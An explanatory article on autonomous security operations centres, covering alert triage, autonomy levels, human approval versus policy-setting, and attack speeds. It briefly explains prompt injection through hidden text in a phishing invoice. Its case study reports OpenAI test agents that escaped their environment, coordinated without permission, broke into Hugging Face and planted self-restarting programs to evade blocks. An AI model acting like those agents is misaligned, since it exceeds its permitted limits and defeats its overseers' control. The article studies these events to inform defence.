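# Autonomous security operations centres: what changes when people set policy and machines handle incidents

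## What does a security operations centre do, and who does the work?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Some organisations staff their own, and others hire a company that monitors many customers. The work starts with alerts, which detection tools send when they find activity that may be an attack. In an autonomous SOC, machines would investigate and respond to most incidents without a person approving each step. People would set the rules beforehand and review the results. Vendors and some practitioners want to build such centres around AI agents, which are language models that choose their own next steps and use tools to do things like search logs or lock accounts.

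SOC teams are usually small. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that the most common size for a fully staffed SOC is 2–10 people and that 79% of SOCs operate around the clock. Keeping one position staffed at all times takes a little over four people working 40-hour weeks, so a team of ten that covers its own nights has about two people on duty at any time.

Practitioners sort analysts into three levels. Level 1 analysts triage alerts, deciding whether each is harmless, needs investigation or must go to someone more senior. Level 2 analysts investigate. Level 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for intruders that no tool has flagged (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*). Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to ROI*, match the levels to roughly 0–2, 3–5 and 6 or more years of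 experience. They add that the levels come from job descriptions, vendor documentation and habit, not from a formal standard.

### One phishing email, from inbox to closed ticket

The following case is invented, at a company with its own SOC, but the division of labour is an ordinary one.

The work begins weeks before the email, with a detection engineer, who writes the rules that turn logs into alerts. Often an analyst does this job as well. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) found that analysts did most of the tedious configuration in the SOCs it studied. The engineer's rules run in the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from mail servers, firewalls, login services and other sources into one searchable store. One rule combines two weak signs: an odd program on somebody's computer and, within the hour, a login to the same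 person's account from a country where the company has no staff.

On Tuesday morning a clerk in accounts gets an invoice that looks like it came from a supplier. She opens the attachment, which starts a hidden script, and types her password into the page that appears. The first alert comes from the EDR (endpoint detection and response), software on each computer that records what programs do, raises alerts and can disconnect the machine from the network. By itself, this alert is weak evidence of an attack, because many legitimate office documents also run scripts. Twenty minutes later someone logs in to the clerk's account from abroad, which matches the engineer's rule and adds a high-severity alert to the queue.

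A third system, the SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), now runs a playbook, a written or programmed sequence of steps for a given kind of incident. The playbook opens a ticket, looks up the sender's domain and the attachment in databases of known threats, and adds the results to the ticket. The domain is two days old and nobody has reported it, and the look-up finds no match for either the domain or the attachment.

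The junior analyst on shift does the triage. He checks whether the clerk is travelling, then rings her. She is at her desk, and she mentions the invoice. He passes the ticket up.

The senior analyst has to find out how far the attack has gone. She searches the SIEM for other copies of the email and finds fourteen, two of which the recipients opened. She reads the EDR's record of what the script did. In the clerk's mailbox she finds a new rule that forwards anything about payments to an outside address, so she checks the other two mailboxes for the same rule. Each search depends on the results of the last one. Meanwhile a level 3 colleague analyses the attachment.

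The next step is containment, which means any action that limits an attack. She locks three accounts and uses the EDR to take two of the three laptops off the network. The third is due to send out the payroll at noon, so she leaves that decision to the SOC manager, who rings the finance director. Casoria and colleagues distinguish between passing work up for skill and passing it up for authority. At a hired SOC, even the manager might lack the authority. A lead analyst at one such firm told Alahmadi and colleagues, "We don't have the authority to shut down communications." The firm notifies the customer, who decides what to do.

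IT staff then rebuild the laptops and reset the passwords. The senior analyst writes up the case and closes the ticket, the manager reviews it, and the detection engineer writes a new rule for suspicious mail forwarding. All this could take a day or two, but real break-ins can take far longer. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a US research facility. They found that the SOC team detected 66% of successful attacks on the day they happened but needed 53 days on average to investigate them.

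### False alarms and missed attacks

The junior analyst could have mistaken harmless activity for an attack, which is called a false positive, or judged a real attack harmless or never noticed it, which is called a false negative.

The 2013 break-in at the US retailer Target was a false negative even though the detection tool worked. As Alahmadi and colleagues retell it, a new $1.6 million tool detected the malware, and the company's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alert to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. They say most SOCs are similarly wary of automatic responses, because detection tools raise so many false alarms that acting on them automatically could disrupt the business.

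Their study (a survey of 20 practitioners, then interviews with 21 in seven SOCs) also shows what false alarms consist of. Some come from bad rules. One interviewee had a customer that sold a product called a drop table, and every sale set off an alert for an attack on the database because "drop table" is also a database command. The same interviewee saw a flood of alerts about vulnerable versions of Java at companies that knew they were running old Java. The interviewees called this kind of alert a benign trigger, meaning that the rule correctly detects an activity for which the organisation has a legitimate reason. A better detector would not remove these alerts, so somebody has to know the organisation well enough to recognise them. SOC teams often lack that knowledge, even about what nearby colleagues are doing. One team investigated a surge of strange network traffic until it learned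 that someone had installed a new security tool without telling them.

This distinction probably explains why SOC staff interviewed in an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues complained about the volume of alerts but did not regard false positives as a significant problem. An analyst can hold both views if most of the unhelpful alerts come from benign triggers.

The "99%" in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper comes from one lead analyst's remark about his own SOC, and they attribute it mostly to benign triggers. Other papers have since repeated it as a finding, including *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025), which says that up to 99% of SOC alerts can be false positives. The proportions reported by Alahmadi and colleagues' survey respondents varied widely. One found a real threat in every 100 alerts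 investigated, and another found 50 in every 200. The 99% figure implies a base rate of 1%, meaning that 1% of alerts are real attacks. This is different from a false positive rate in the statistical sense, which is the share of *harmless* alerts that someone wrongly labels malicious.

### How many alerts?

Mohsin and colleagues quote a workload of 4,484 alerts a day, with 67% ignored. They credit "a global study", which is Vectra AI's *2023 State of Threat Detection* (2023). Vectra, which sells threat-detection software, commissioned the polling firm Sapio Research to survey 2,000 analysts at organisations with more than 1,000 employees in March and April 2023. The figures are therefore averages of what analysts reported, not counts from logs. The word "ignored" is also doubtful, because it appears in the report's summary, while the body describes analysts as "unable to deal with" those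 alerts. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) gives similar figures from a newer survey, with an average of 4,330 alerts a day and seven staff, who investigate 37% of them.

Actual counts are rarer and much more scattered. Yang and colleagues studied logs of 115 million alerts from a single network-monitoring tool in a SOC of nine people. The logs ran from April 2018 to July 2022, with 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day in different periods. About 0.01% of the alerts belonged to successful attacks, 49% were benign triggers, and at least 27% were failed attempts. The base rate of attacks is therefore about one in ten thousand if only successful attacks count, but more than one in four if failed attempts count too. Of the 11 successful attacks in those years, 4 were undetectable from the network alerts. The SOC served a research centre with a deliberately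 open network, which Yang and colleagues say does not represent companies in general.

*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) reports that six rules in one of a company's several security tools produced 15,060 alerts on its network in a week that included a simulated attack. That is about 2,150 alerts a day, not counting those from the other tools.

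Casoria and colleagues looked for a standard benchmark for alert volume and found none. They report volumes from a few hundred to well over ten thousand a day, and one industry source they cite puts the median organisation at roughly 100. Some of the spread comes from size and tuning, but much of it must come from counting at different points. One intruder can set off many alerts, as when a compromised database server at the supercomputing centre produced 1,069 of a single type. Software then merges and discards many alerts before a person sees the queue. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on investigating attacks with a language model, reports that one SOC received thousands of raw alerts a day in December 2025, and that hundreds still needed a person after filtering. Analysts spent 10 to 20 minutes on each high-severity alert.

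Staffing depends on the second of those counts. SANS, a security training organisation, has calculated that 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would occupy nearly 94 analysts. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a person opens every raw alert. At 15 minutes each, 200 filtered alerts would take 50 hours a day, enough to fully occupy six to seven analysts every day of the year. That is still too much for a team of ten or fewer, so the case for automation holds even at the lower figure.

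### What machines already did, and what an agent adds

Software took over parts of this work long before language models. Correlation rules, like the one that caught the clerk's case, combine signs that wouldn't justify an analyst's time on their own. In an example from Uetz and colleagues, a crashing PDF reader, a newly created user and heavy outbound traffic on one machine within a day may mean malware is sending data out.

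Rules of this sort can work surprisingly well. Uetz and colleagues scored alerts by five simple properties: the severity label, how many other alerts the same machine or user had set off, how varied those were, how rare the alert type was, and whether it recurred on a schedule. They measured how well the scores ranked real alerts above false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The combined score averaged 0.92 across eight datasets, compared with 0.72 for the severity label alone. The data came from one company and four test environments, so the method may do worse in a working SOC. But it needs no training data and almost no computing power, so an AI triage product ought to outperform it to be worth buying.

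Playbooks automated the response side. A SOAR can block an address, isolate a computer or revoke someone's access with little human input, and since 2020 the supercomputing centre has used a router that blocks the sources of some alerts in real time with no analyst involved. Machines were therefore already acting without approval, but only in situations that somebody had foreseen and written steps for.

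In the clerk's case, the playbook looked up a domain, found nothing and stopped, because its author had written no further step. An AI agent chooses each query itself as results come in. It could notice that the two-day-old domain differs from the real supplier's by one letter, search for other mail from the same server, find the foreign login, and then check the mailbox rules. This is the senior analyst's part of the work. *SherAgent* aims to do it with a language model that works backwards from an alert through repeated rounds of querying and filtering. An agent is less predictable than a playbook, which a manager can read in advance to learn every action it might take.

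SOCs already use AI widely, but mostly informally. Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* reports that 79% of the 444 respondents to the 2026 SANS survey used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. Casoria and colleagues reviewed the research on language models in SOCs and found that the models assisted staff under human supervision and seldom made decisions.

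An AI agent that investigates phishing has to read what the attacker wrote, which exposes it to prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material the agent will read, in order to change what the agent does. For example, a phishing invoice might include a line of white text on a white page stating that the security team has already cleared the sender.

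## What would make such a centre autonomous?

Autonomy comes in degrees. Mohsin and colleagues divide it into five levels, adapted from SAE J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation in cars. The examples in this table are shortened from theirs.

| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Manual | People do everything | An analyst reads raw logs in the SIEM and blocks addresses one at a time |
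| 1. Assisted | Software ranks or recommends, and people decide | The SIEM scores alerts by severity, and an analyst reviews the high scores and resets passwords |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Software prepares a response and waits for approval of critical actions | A SOAR starts isolating infected machines but asks before it cuts off a critical server |
| 3. Conditionally autonomous | Software carries out defined tasks, and people watch and handle exceptions | Software removes phishing emails from mailboxes and isolates compromised computers |
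| 4. Fully autonomous | Software runs most of the SOC, and people set policy and audit | Software contains a ransomware attack (malware that locks files for ransom), starts the recovery and writes the report |

Autonomy levels describe individual tasks better than whole SOCs. The supercomputing centre's router blocks some addresses without an analyst, which puts it at level 3 or 4, but the centre's staff need weeks to investigate a break-in. Mohsin and colleagues also rate tasks separately, on a scale from 0 (manual) to 1 (fully autonomous). They give 0.8–1.0 to blocking a known malicious address, 0.4–0.7 to sorting phishing emails with human review, and 0.1–0.3 to investigating an attack on a previously unknown software flaw.

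They propose a formula for how much autonomy a task should have:

$$A = 1 - (\lambda_1 C + \lambda_2 R)(1 - T)$$

Here A is autonomy, C is the task's complexity, R is its risk, T is trust in the machine, and the two λs are weights. All are between 0 and 1. Trust is a weighted average of how explainable the machine's output is, how well it has performed, and how certain it is. If both λs are 0.5, complexity is 0.4, risk is 0.8 and trust is 0.2, autonomy is 0.52, which is level 2. Raising trust to 0.5 raises autonomy to 0.7, which is level 3.

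The formula expresses the sensible idea that a SOC should give a machine more freedom as its record improves, but it works better as a list of factors to consider than as a way to calculate autonomy. When trust is 1, autonomy is also 1 whatever the risk, so a fully trusted machine could shut down a hospital's servers without asking anyone. When both weights are 1 and trust is 0, the most complex and risky task gets an autonomy of −1, which has no meaning.

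### Gathering, analysing, deciding, acting

A single score also leaves out which part of the work the machine does. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

Imagine two SOCs that both handle the clerk's phishing case at level 2, with a person authorising the containment.

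| Stage | First SOC | Second SOC |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | An agent searches the logs and mailboxes | An analyst searches them |
| Analysing | The agent concludes that the attacker may control three accounts | The analyst reaches the same conclusion |
| Deciding | The agent proposes locking the accounts, and an analyst agrees | The analyst chooses to lock them |
| Acting | Software locks the accounts | Software locks the accounts, isolates the laptops and deletes all fourteen emails |

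The analyst in the first SOC saves hours of searching, but she approves a conclusion she did not reach herself. If the agent missed a fourth account, she probably will too. The analyst in the second SOC knows why she is locking the accounts, but the attacker can keep using them while she searches.

Closing an alert is also a decision, but it is easy to overlook because nothing visible happens. Mohsin and colleagues let AI dismiss false positives by itself from level 2 onwards, although they want analysts to stay involved. A SOC could therefore require approval for every account lock and still let a machine decide which alerts analysts never see. If the machine wrongly closed the alert about the clerk's foreign login, no analyst would be asked to approve anything.

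### Approval, supervision and policy-setting

Arrangements between people and machines differ in what happens when nobody responds. Under approval, a person must agree before each consequential action, so the clerk's account stays open while the senior analyst is at lunch. Under supervision, the machine acts while a person watches and can interrupt, so it locks the account unless the analyst stops it. Under policy-setting, people fix the rules beforehand and review the results afterwards, so nobody needs to watch the machine act. The SOC manager might decide in January that an agent may isolate any laptop outside the finance department, and read a list of isolated laptops every Friday.

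Supervision differs from policy-setting only if the person has time to interrupt. Software can lock an account in about a second, so a supervisor can undo the lock but can hardly prevent it. She has a better chance of stopping a slow action, such as rebuilding forty computers one after another.

The industry's usual terms are human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", which correspond roughly to approval, supervision and policy-setting, but people use them loosely. Mohsin and colleagues put "human-in-the-loop" in the title of level 3 and then describe its analysts as on the loop. Elastic, which sells security software, describes a "human-on-the-loop model" in *A blueprint for implementing agentic security operations*, but its analysts "validate, judge, and approve high-stakes actions", which puts them in the loop for those actions.

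Elastic's arrangement also reverses the roles in an autonomous SOC, where people are supposed to make the plan and the machine to carry it out. Elastic's agents investigate and prepare the response, and then a person authorises it. Many products on sale offer this kind of help. The research firm Gartner listed eight common uses of "AI SOC agents" in an October 2025 note, *Innovation Insight: AI SOC Agents*, which the vendor Sangfor has reprinted. Only one use includes carrying out a response, and Gartner says that only some agents can do it. The others are tasks such as triage, summaries and suggested searches.

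SOCs are more evenly divided in how they use the tools. Prophet Security, which sells such agents, commissioned a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners in 2026. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained* gives the results for the teams that already use AI, about 100 of them (40% of the sample). In 44% of these teams, AI recommends actions and a person executes them, and another 13% limit AI to triage. AI carries out only low-risk actions by itself in 30%, and both low-risk and medium-risk actions in 13%. So 43% let AI act without approval in at least some cases. Vectra AI's summary gives the figure as "only 30%", which omits the teams that also allow medium-risk actions.

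In the same survey, 57% of the teams said a person reviews every verdict before the case closes. Such a team can still automate its response. For example, a machine can block an address at once, and an analyst can review the block an hour later before closing the case.

### Analysts as pilots

IBM, which sells security services, argues for going further. In *How agentic AI enables an autonomous SOC with minimal human involvement*, Velisaris compares analysts with airline pilots. He argues that machines fly commercial aircraft and pilots intervene in limited situations. Similarly, software would handle a SOC's standard operations, and "SOC pilots" would choose when to get involved, taking command when something new and uncertain came up. This would appeal to a small team that cannot keep up with its alerts.

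According to Velisaris, this hasn't happened yet because security teams want a degree of certainty before they let software act, and the software often lacks basic facts. An EDR can respond automatically because it has the relevant facts about the computers it runs on. But a playbook that quarantines any infected machine except a server cannot run if nobody has recorded whether the machine is a server. At present an analyst finds the missing facts by looking through one system after another.

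IBM's agent, ATOM (autonomous threat operations machine), is meant to do this instead. It writes a task list for investigating the alert and gets missing facts from other agents connected to asset databases and security tools. In Velisaris's example, ATOM infers from a computer's name and its place on the network that it is a workstation. It then devises a response to that alert, such as a command to the EDR. People have not fixed the response in advance here either, and Velisaris does not say who, if anyone, must approve it.

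ATOM's reasoning could easily fail in the clerk's case, because the third laptop would look like an ordinary workstation and an asset database might not record that it was about to send out the payroll.

Velisaris also mentions a large cloud company whose SOC needs little human involvement because it understands every technology and asset it uses. He doesn't name the company or give figures, so this is weak evidence, but the reasoning is plausible. If he is right, autonomy depends on the organisation as well as the agent. A company can automate a lot even with playbooks if its inventory is complete and current, but otherwise it has to let an agent guess.

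The pilot comparison has two problems. Pilots stay in the cockpit for the whole flight, so the comparison fits supervision rather than policy-setting. Attackers can also study a SOC's software and look for ways around it, a problem that weather doesn't pose for an autopilot. Velisaris himself says it is "still unknown" whether AI will let analysts become pilots.

### Forrester's objections to playbooks, applied to agents

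Attackers are central to the case against the idea, which Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, made in *The “Autonomous SOC” Is A Pipe Dream*. Vectra AI dates the post to 26 October 2022, and five days later Comeau (2022) called it recent in *Is an Autonomous SOC Possible?*. Those dates put the post a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Mellen was writing about playbooks and older kinds of machine learning.

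She was also arguing against a stronger claim than the one debated today. She defined "autonomous" as working without direct human control, and described a system that a company could set and forget. Even at level 4, Mohsin and colleagues have people set policy and audit decisions. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "autonomous" means, but several of her arguments would matter under any definition.

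One is that every step added to a playbook narrows the cases it fits. Her example is a playbook for malicious files that arrive by email. It isolates the computer, looks the file up on VirusTotal (a service that checks files for malware), confirms it is malicious, deletes the file and the email, and blocks the sender. This is useful to a team that often sees exactly that attack, but much less so when the attack varies. Mellen wrote that SOCs struggle to get much value beyond five to ten playbooks, most of which only add information to alerts. She gave no data for the figure.

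This objection mostly doesn't apply to AI agents, because an agent can try something else when a look-up finds nothing. But errors accumulate over long chains of steps. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it will complete six steps correctly only about 74% of the time. This fits Mellen's later comment, in Tines' *Is the future of the SOC autonomous?*, a follow-up to a webinar from early 2025, that many companies give each agent one specific task and that this helps accuracy.

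Her main argument was that attackers break the rules that security tools depend on. A machine can master chess because the game has a finite set of rules that both players accept. An attacker who encounters an EDR will bypass it or target something it does not cover. This argument still holds, because an agent that starts from alerts cannot investigate an attack that triggers none, and the supercomputing centre suffered several attacks that its network alerts could not reveal. Prompt injection makes the problem worse because the attacker can now try to mislead the agent directly. However, a human analyst who starts from the same alerts would also miss attacks that trigger none. The argument therefore shows that some attacks will get through any SOC, but not that a person should approve every response.

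Mellen also warned that simple automation goes wrong without human checks. Software that removes departing employees' accounts might lock out the chief executive if nobody confirms who has left. An agent might do better than a playbook, for example by detecting that the chief executive has meetings all week. But it would still need access to the right information and something to prompt it to check.

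The claim that technology is "simply not capable of human ingenuity" has aged worst. Forrester's own analysts now write as if machines were inventive. Forrester's *Allie Mellen* page lists an April 2026 post in which her colleague Jeff Pollard says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model helps prove that machines can find previously unknown vulnerabilities at scale. In a July post, Pollard discusses an OpenAI evaluation that became a real security incident at another company, Hugging Face. Finding vulnerabilities is different from investigating incidents, but after these events it is hard to argue against autonomy on the grounds that machines lack inventiveness. The Hugging Face incident suggests a different worry, that an inventive agent may not stay within the limits people set for it.

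Mellen's emphasis has changed too. In August 2026, Vectra AI reports, she told buyers to examine accuracy, repeatability, explainability and how vendors test their systems. "It's difficult to trust a technology that won't always answer in the same way," she said. This is nearly the opposite of her 2022 complaint that automation was too rigid. The problem is especially serious for setting policy, because an agent that handles an alert correctly one day may handle an identical one differently the next, so a manager who sets its rules has to approve a range of behaviour in advance.

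One response is to put an agent inside a playbook. According to Vectra AI, engineers from a large online platform said at the 2026 Black Hat security conference they had "abandoned unconstrained agent autonomy". They switched to what they called a "bounded creativity model", built with LangGraph, a toolkit in which developers lay out the paths an agent can take.

Mellen gave a stricter answer in the Tines interview, saying that an analyst must validate everything the AI does because the analyst is responsible for the result. This rules out an arrangement in which people set policy and machines handle incidents. It also limits the savings, since a SOC with 200 alerts a day would still need 200 daily reviews. The only time saved would be the difference between investigating an alert and checking the AI's investigation.

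### Gartner moves from "never" to "not yet"

Gartner once rejected the idea as flatly as Forrester did. Riedel Networks' *Predict 2025* advertises a Gartner report titled "There Will Never Be an Autonomous SOC". In Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (2025), the Gartner analyst Pete Shoard argued that complete automation is impossible because it would require flawless accuracy. That standard is too high, because people make mistakes too. At Target's SOC, for example, nobody acted on a correct alert. A fairer test would compare the harm from the machine's errors with the harm from the errors and delays of the people it replaces.

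Shoard also argued that by the time a team has automated one problem, ten new ones have appeared. This argument, like Mellen's point about narrow playbooks, is strongest when a person has to write each automation by hand.

Gartner's later wording is more cautious. The October 2025 note that Sangfor reprints says "today's capabilities" are no replacement for human operators, claimed benefits are mostly unproven, and buying agents is not "an instant journey to an autonomous SOC". A December 2025 Gartner article, in @IT's *AIエージェントはセキュリティ運用の未来をどうけん引するか*, calls full autonomy currently unrealistic and says complex decisions still need human oversight. Gartner employs many analysts, so the difference may reflect who wrote each piece rather than a change of mind.

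In February 2026 Gartner (2026) advised companies to build "human-in-the-loop frameworks" into processes that use AI. In June it published its *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2026*, a yearly chart of how expectations for new technologies rise and fall. According to Help Net Security's *Gartner* (2026), AI SOC agents are at the chart's "Peak of Inflated Expectations". Gartner estimates their market penetration at 1% to 5%, according to Vectra AI. In Prophet Security's survey, 40% of teams already use AI, but this probably includes many tools that Gartner would not call agents.

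Gartner also predicts that 70% of large SOCs will try out AI agents by 2028 but that "only 15% will achieve measurable improvements without structured evaluation". Help Net Security's headline, "Only 15% will see results", omits the condition. Under Gartner's forecast, SOCs that test their agents properly could do better.

### What research supports so far

Little of the research on AI in SOCs comes from working SOCs. In their May 2026 survey, Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 119 publications on AI for screening alerts and graded the 87 core studies by where their evidence came from. The top grade was for evidence from production systems or the field, the middle grade for public benchmarks and realistic simulations, and the lowest for limited or synthetic data. Only a small share of the studies earned the top grade. Most of what the senior analyst did in the clerk's case was piece separate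 alerts together into one attack, and representative studies of that task were overwhelmingly in the middle grade.

Ndichu and colleagues found persistent gaps in real-world testing, in resistance to attackers who try to fool the software, and in how well a system that works in one organisation works in another. An agent that decides alone whether to cut off a critical server would have to be reliable in all three respects, so the evidence does not yet support full autonomy for critical decisions. The survey may understate recent progress on AI agents because, with three exceptions, its core group included preprints only if they had at least ten citations by early April 2026. Few papers from the preceding months could have met that condition.

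## Are attacks too fast for people to approve each response?

The main argument for removing approval is that an attacker can do serious damage while a SOC waits for someone to approve a response. *Autonomous AI Defense* (Aubley, 2026) calls for taking AI "off the leash" so that defenders can detect and fix threats at machine speed. Rapid7, which sells security software, says many SOC procedures are still based on the assumption that there will be time between the stages of an attack. To test the argument, we need to know how fast attackers move and where a SOC loses time.

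### How fast attackers move

Two companies that investigate break-ins published figures for 2025. CrowdStrike (2026), which also sells security software, measures breakout time, the time between an attacker's first access and a move to another system. Google-owned Mandiant (2026) measures dwell time, which is how long an intruder is inside before anyone detects the break-in, and how quickly one criminal group hands its access to another.

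| Measure | Figure for 2025 | Kind of figure | Whose cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | 29 minutes | Average | Criminal intrusions seen by CrowdStrike |
| Fastest breakout | 27 seconds | Record | One intrusion seen by CrowdStrike |
| Start of data theft | Within 4 minutes of access | Single case | One intrusion seen by CrowdStrike |
| Hand-off to another group | 22 seconds | Median | The 9% of Mandiant investigations that involved a hand-off |
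| Dwell time | 14 days | Median | Mandiant investigations of targeted attacks |

The 29-minute average breakout time matters most to whether people can approve each response. CrowdStrike describes it as 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. A few slow intrusions can pull an average up, so the typical breakout may be faster than 29 minutes. The figure also leaves out intruders who never reached another system, including any that a SOC stopped in time.

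The 27-second record is a weaker argument for autonomy than it looks, because although no person could approve a response that quickly, an AI agent might not finish investigating in that time either. A company protects itself against such an attack mainly by limiting what one stolen account or infected computer can reach. In the four-minute case reported in SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026), the harm began so early that breakout time may not have mattered.

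The 22-second figure is the median time between one criminal group breaking in and handing its access to another, which then does something like deploying ransomware. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts that median at more than eight hours in 2022, and SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports the fall to 22 seconds. The second group still has to do its work after the hand-off, so 22 seconds isn't the time a SOC has to prevent damage. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that hand-offs appeared in only 9% of the 2025 investigations, so a hand-off within 22 seconds happened in roughly one investigation in twenty.

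But detection often takes far longer than approval. daily.dev's summary of Mandiant's findings gives a median dwell time (how long an intruder goes undetected) of 14 days, up from the previous year. Mandiant attributes the rise to espionage groups and insiders who try to stay hidden. In about half of these cases nobody noticed the intruder for two weeks or more, so saving ten minutes on approval would have made no difference. The median is probably lower across all intrusions, because a company that stops an intruder within an hour has less reason to hire outside investigators like Mandiant.

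### Where a SOC loses time

Measured times for triage, approval and containment are much harder to find than attackers' times, so the table below uses invented timings for the clerk's phishing case to illustrate how delays add up. The exceptions are the 20 minutes before the foreign login, which come from the original example, and the analyst's 15 minutes of triage, which is the middle of the range in the *SherAgent* paper. The table is not evidence about real SOCs. All times are in minutes after the clerk opens the attachment.

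| Event | Analysts investigate and approve | Agent investigates, analyst approves | Agent investigates and acts under a standing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity alert | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Triage starts | 35 | 20 | 20 |
| Triage ends | 50 | 23 | 23 |
| Analyst approves | 60 | 33 | Not needed |
| Software locks the account | 61 | 34 | 24 |

An attacker moving at the average speed CrowdStrike reports reaches another system at minute 29, and only the standing rule allows a response before then. However, the agent accounts for 27 of the 37 minutes saved, and a SOC can have those while keeping approval. Using the agent with analyst approval would also be fast enough if the analyst answered in under five minutes instead of ten.

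An analyst who is at her desk with nothing urgent to do can realistically approve a response in five minutes. That is much less likely at three in the morning, when the two people on duty might both be busy. A hired SOC may also have to wait for its customer to answer the phone. Approval could then take an hour, and a standing rule would save most of that time.

Automating the response does not shorten the 20 minutes before the high-severity alert, which make up more than two-thirds of the attacker's 29 minutes. The SOC could act on the earlier, weaker alert about the script, but it would then interrupt more legitimate work. Automation also does not settle whether to disconnect the payroll laptop.

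### The attack on Hugging Face

Attacks by AI agents could leave defenders with even less time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had left a test environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards turned off. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a review published by the research organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

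Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including the agents' preparations on other companies' systems, according to the investigation summary reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). That is an average of more than five a minute.

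Even so, Hugging Face had hours to respond. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents took 4 hours 53 minutes to get from their first foothold to full control of a production server. According to noze, they had that control by 19:53 UTC on Saturday, which would put the foothold at about 15:00. At 22:43 they used a stolen credential to gain administrator access to several groups of servers. Their last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut off network access, so they were inside for about 47 hours.

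Full control of a server comes later than breakout, so the 4 hours 53 minutes is not comparable with CrowdStrike's 29 minutes. But it was long enough for a person to approve a response. If a responder had received a clear warning at 15:15 and taken half an hour to agree to shut down the affected service, she would still have acted about four hours before the agents controlled a server. She might have been too late to protect every credential, though. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent getting Hugging Face's production credentials to leak on 11 July, before it had run any commands there. Credentials that have leaked need to be replaced.

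### What Hugging Face's defenders noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with detecting the break-in, which came to light when the company used a language model to triage security data and several signals were combined. The company's later technical timeline showed a problem with alerting. According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), an AI agent connected the signals, but the security system underestimated their severity and did not page the staff on call. noze's account of the same timeline differs slightly, saying that the signals never formed a single picture during the attack, but it also says that the system rated the alerts too low.

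The attack was hard to rate because most of it failed. SANS says each early probe on its own fell below the threshold for escalation. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as writing that the successful path was "hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones".

So waiting for approval didn't delay the response, at least at the start, because the system had not requested any. Removing the approval step would probably not have helped either, because a system that rates a break-in as minor would not disconnect a server even if it were allowed to. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting to involve a person sooner, so that a serious signal "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week".

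Approval could have become a problem later in the attack. The agents set up a network of self-restarting programs across eleven servers and found new routes out when defenders blocked old ones. Agents like these can open new routes faster than an analyst can approve blocks. Hugging Face's team instead shut down the component that the agents had exploited and cut internal network access. A SOC facing such an attacker can automate the small blocks or have a person approve one broader block.

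AI was most clearly useful in the investigation. Hugging Face ran AI agents over more than 17,000 recorded events and says they did in hours what would usually take days. This helped the team contain the attack as well as reconstruct it, because they had to know which credentials the attackers had stolen to replace them. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the team recovered after decoding the attackers' data.

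The investigation also showed how a SOC can lose the use of its AI during an incident. Hugging Face first tried commercial models run by other companies, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own servers. A SOC that relies on agents to respond within seconds would have a serious problem if safety filters kept them from processing the evidence.

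Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes a passage in which Hugging Face says that agents increase the number of paths an attacker can test, the speed at which he can replace failed ones and "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". The extra evidence is a reason to automate investigation even if people keep approving responses.

The danger may still be greater than this case suggests. Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Neither goal required damaging anything. A ransomware group with the same access could have started locking files on Saturday night. OpenAI expects attackers to use similar groups of agents and improve on them. If this forecast is right, defenders may have less than 47 hours to respond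 to future attacks.

### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI had its own alerts, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In this case, people had plenty of time to decide how to respond.

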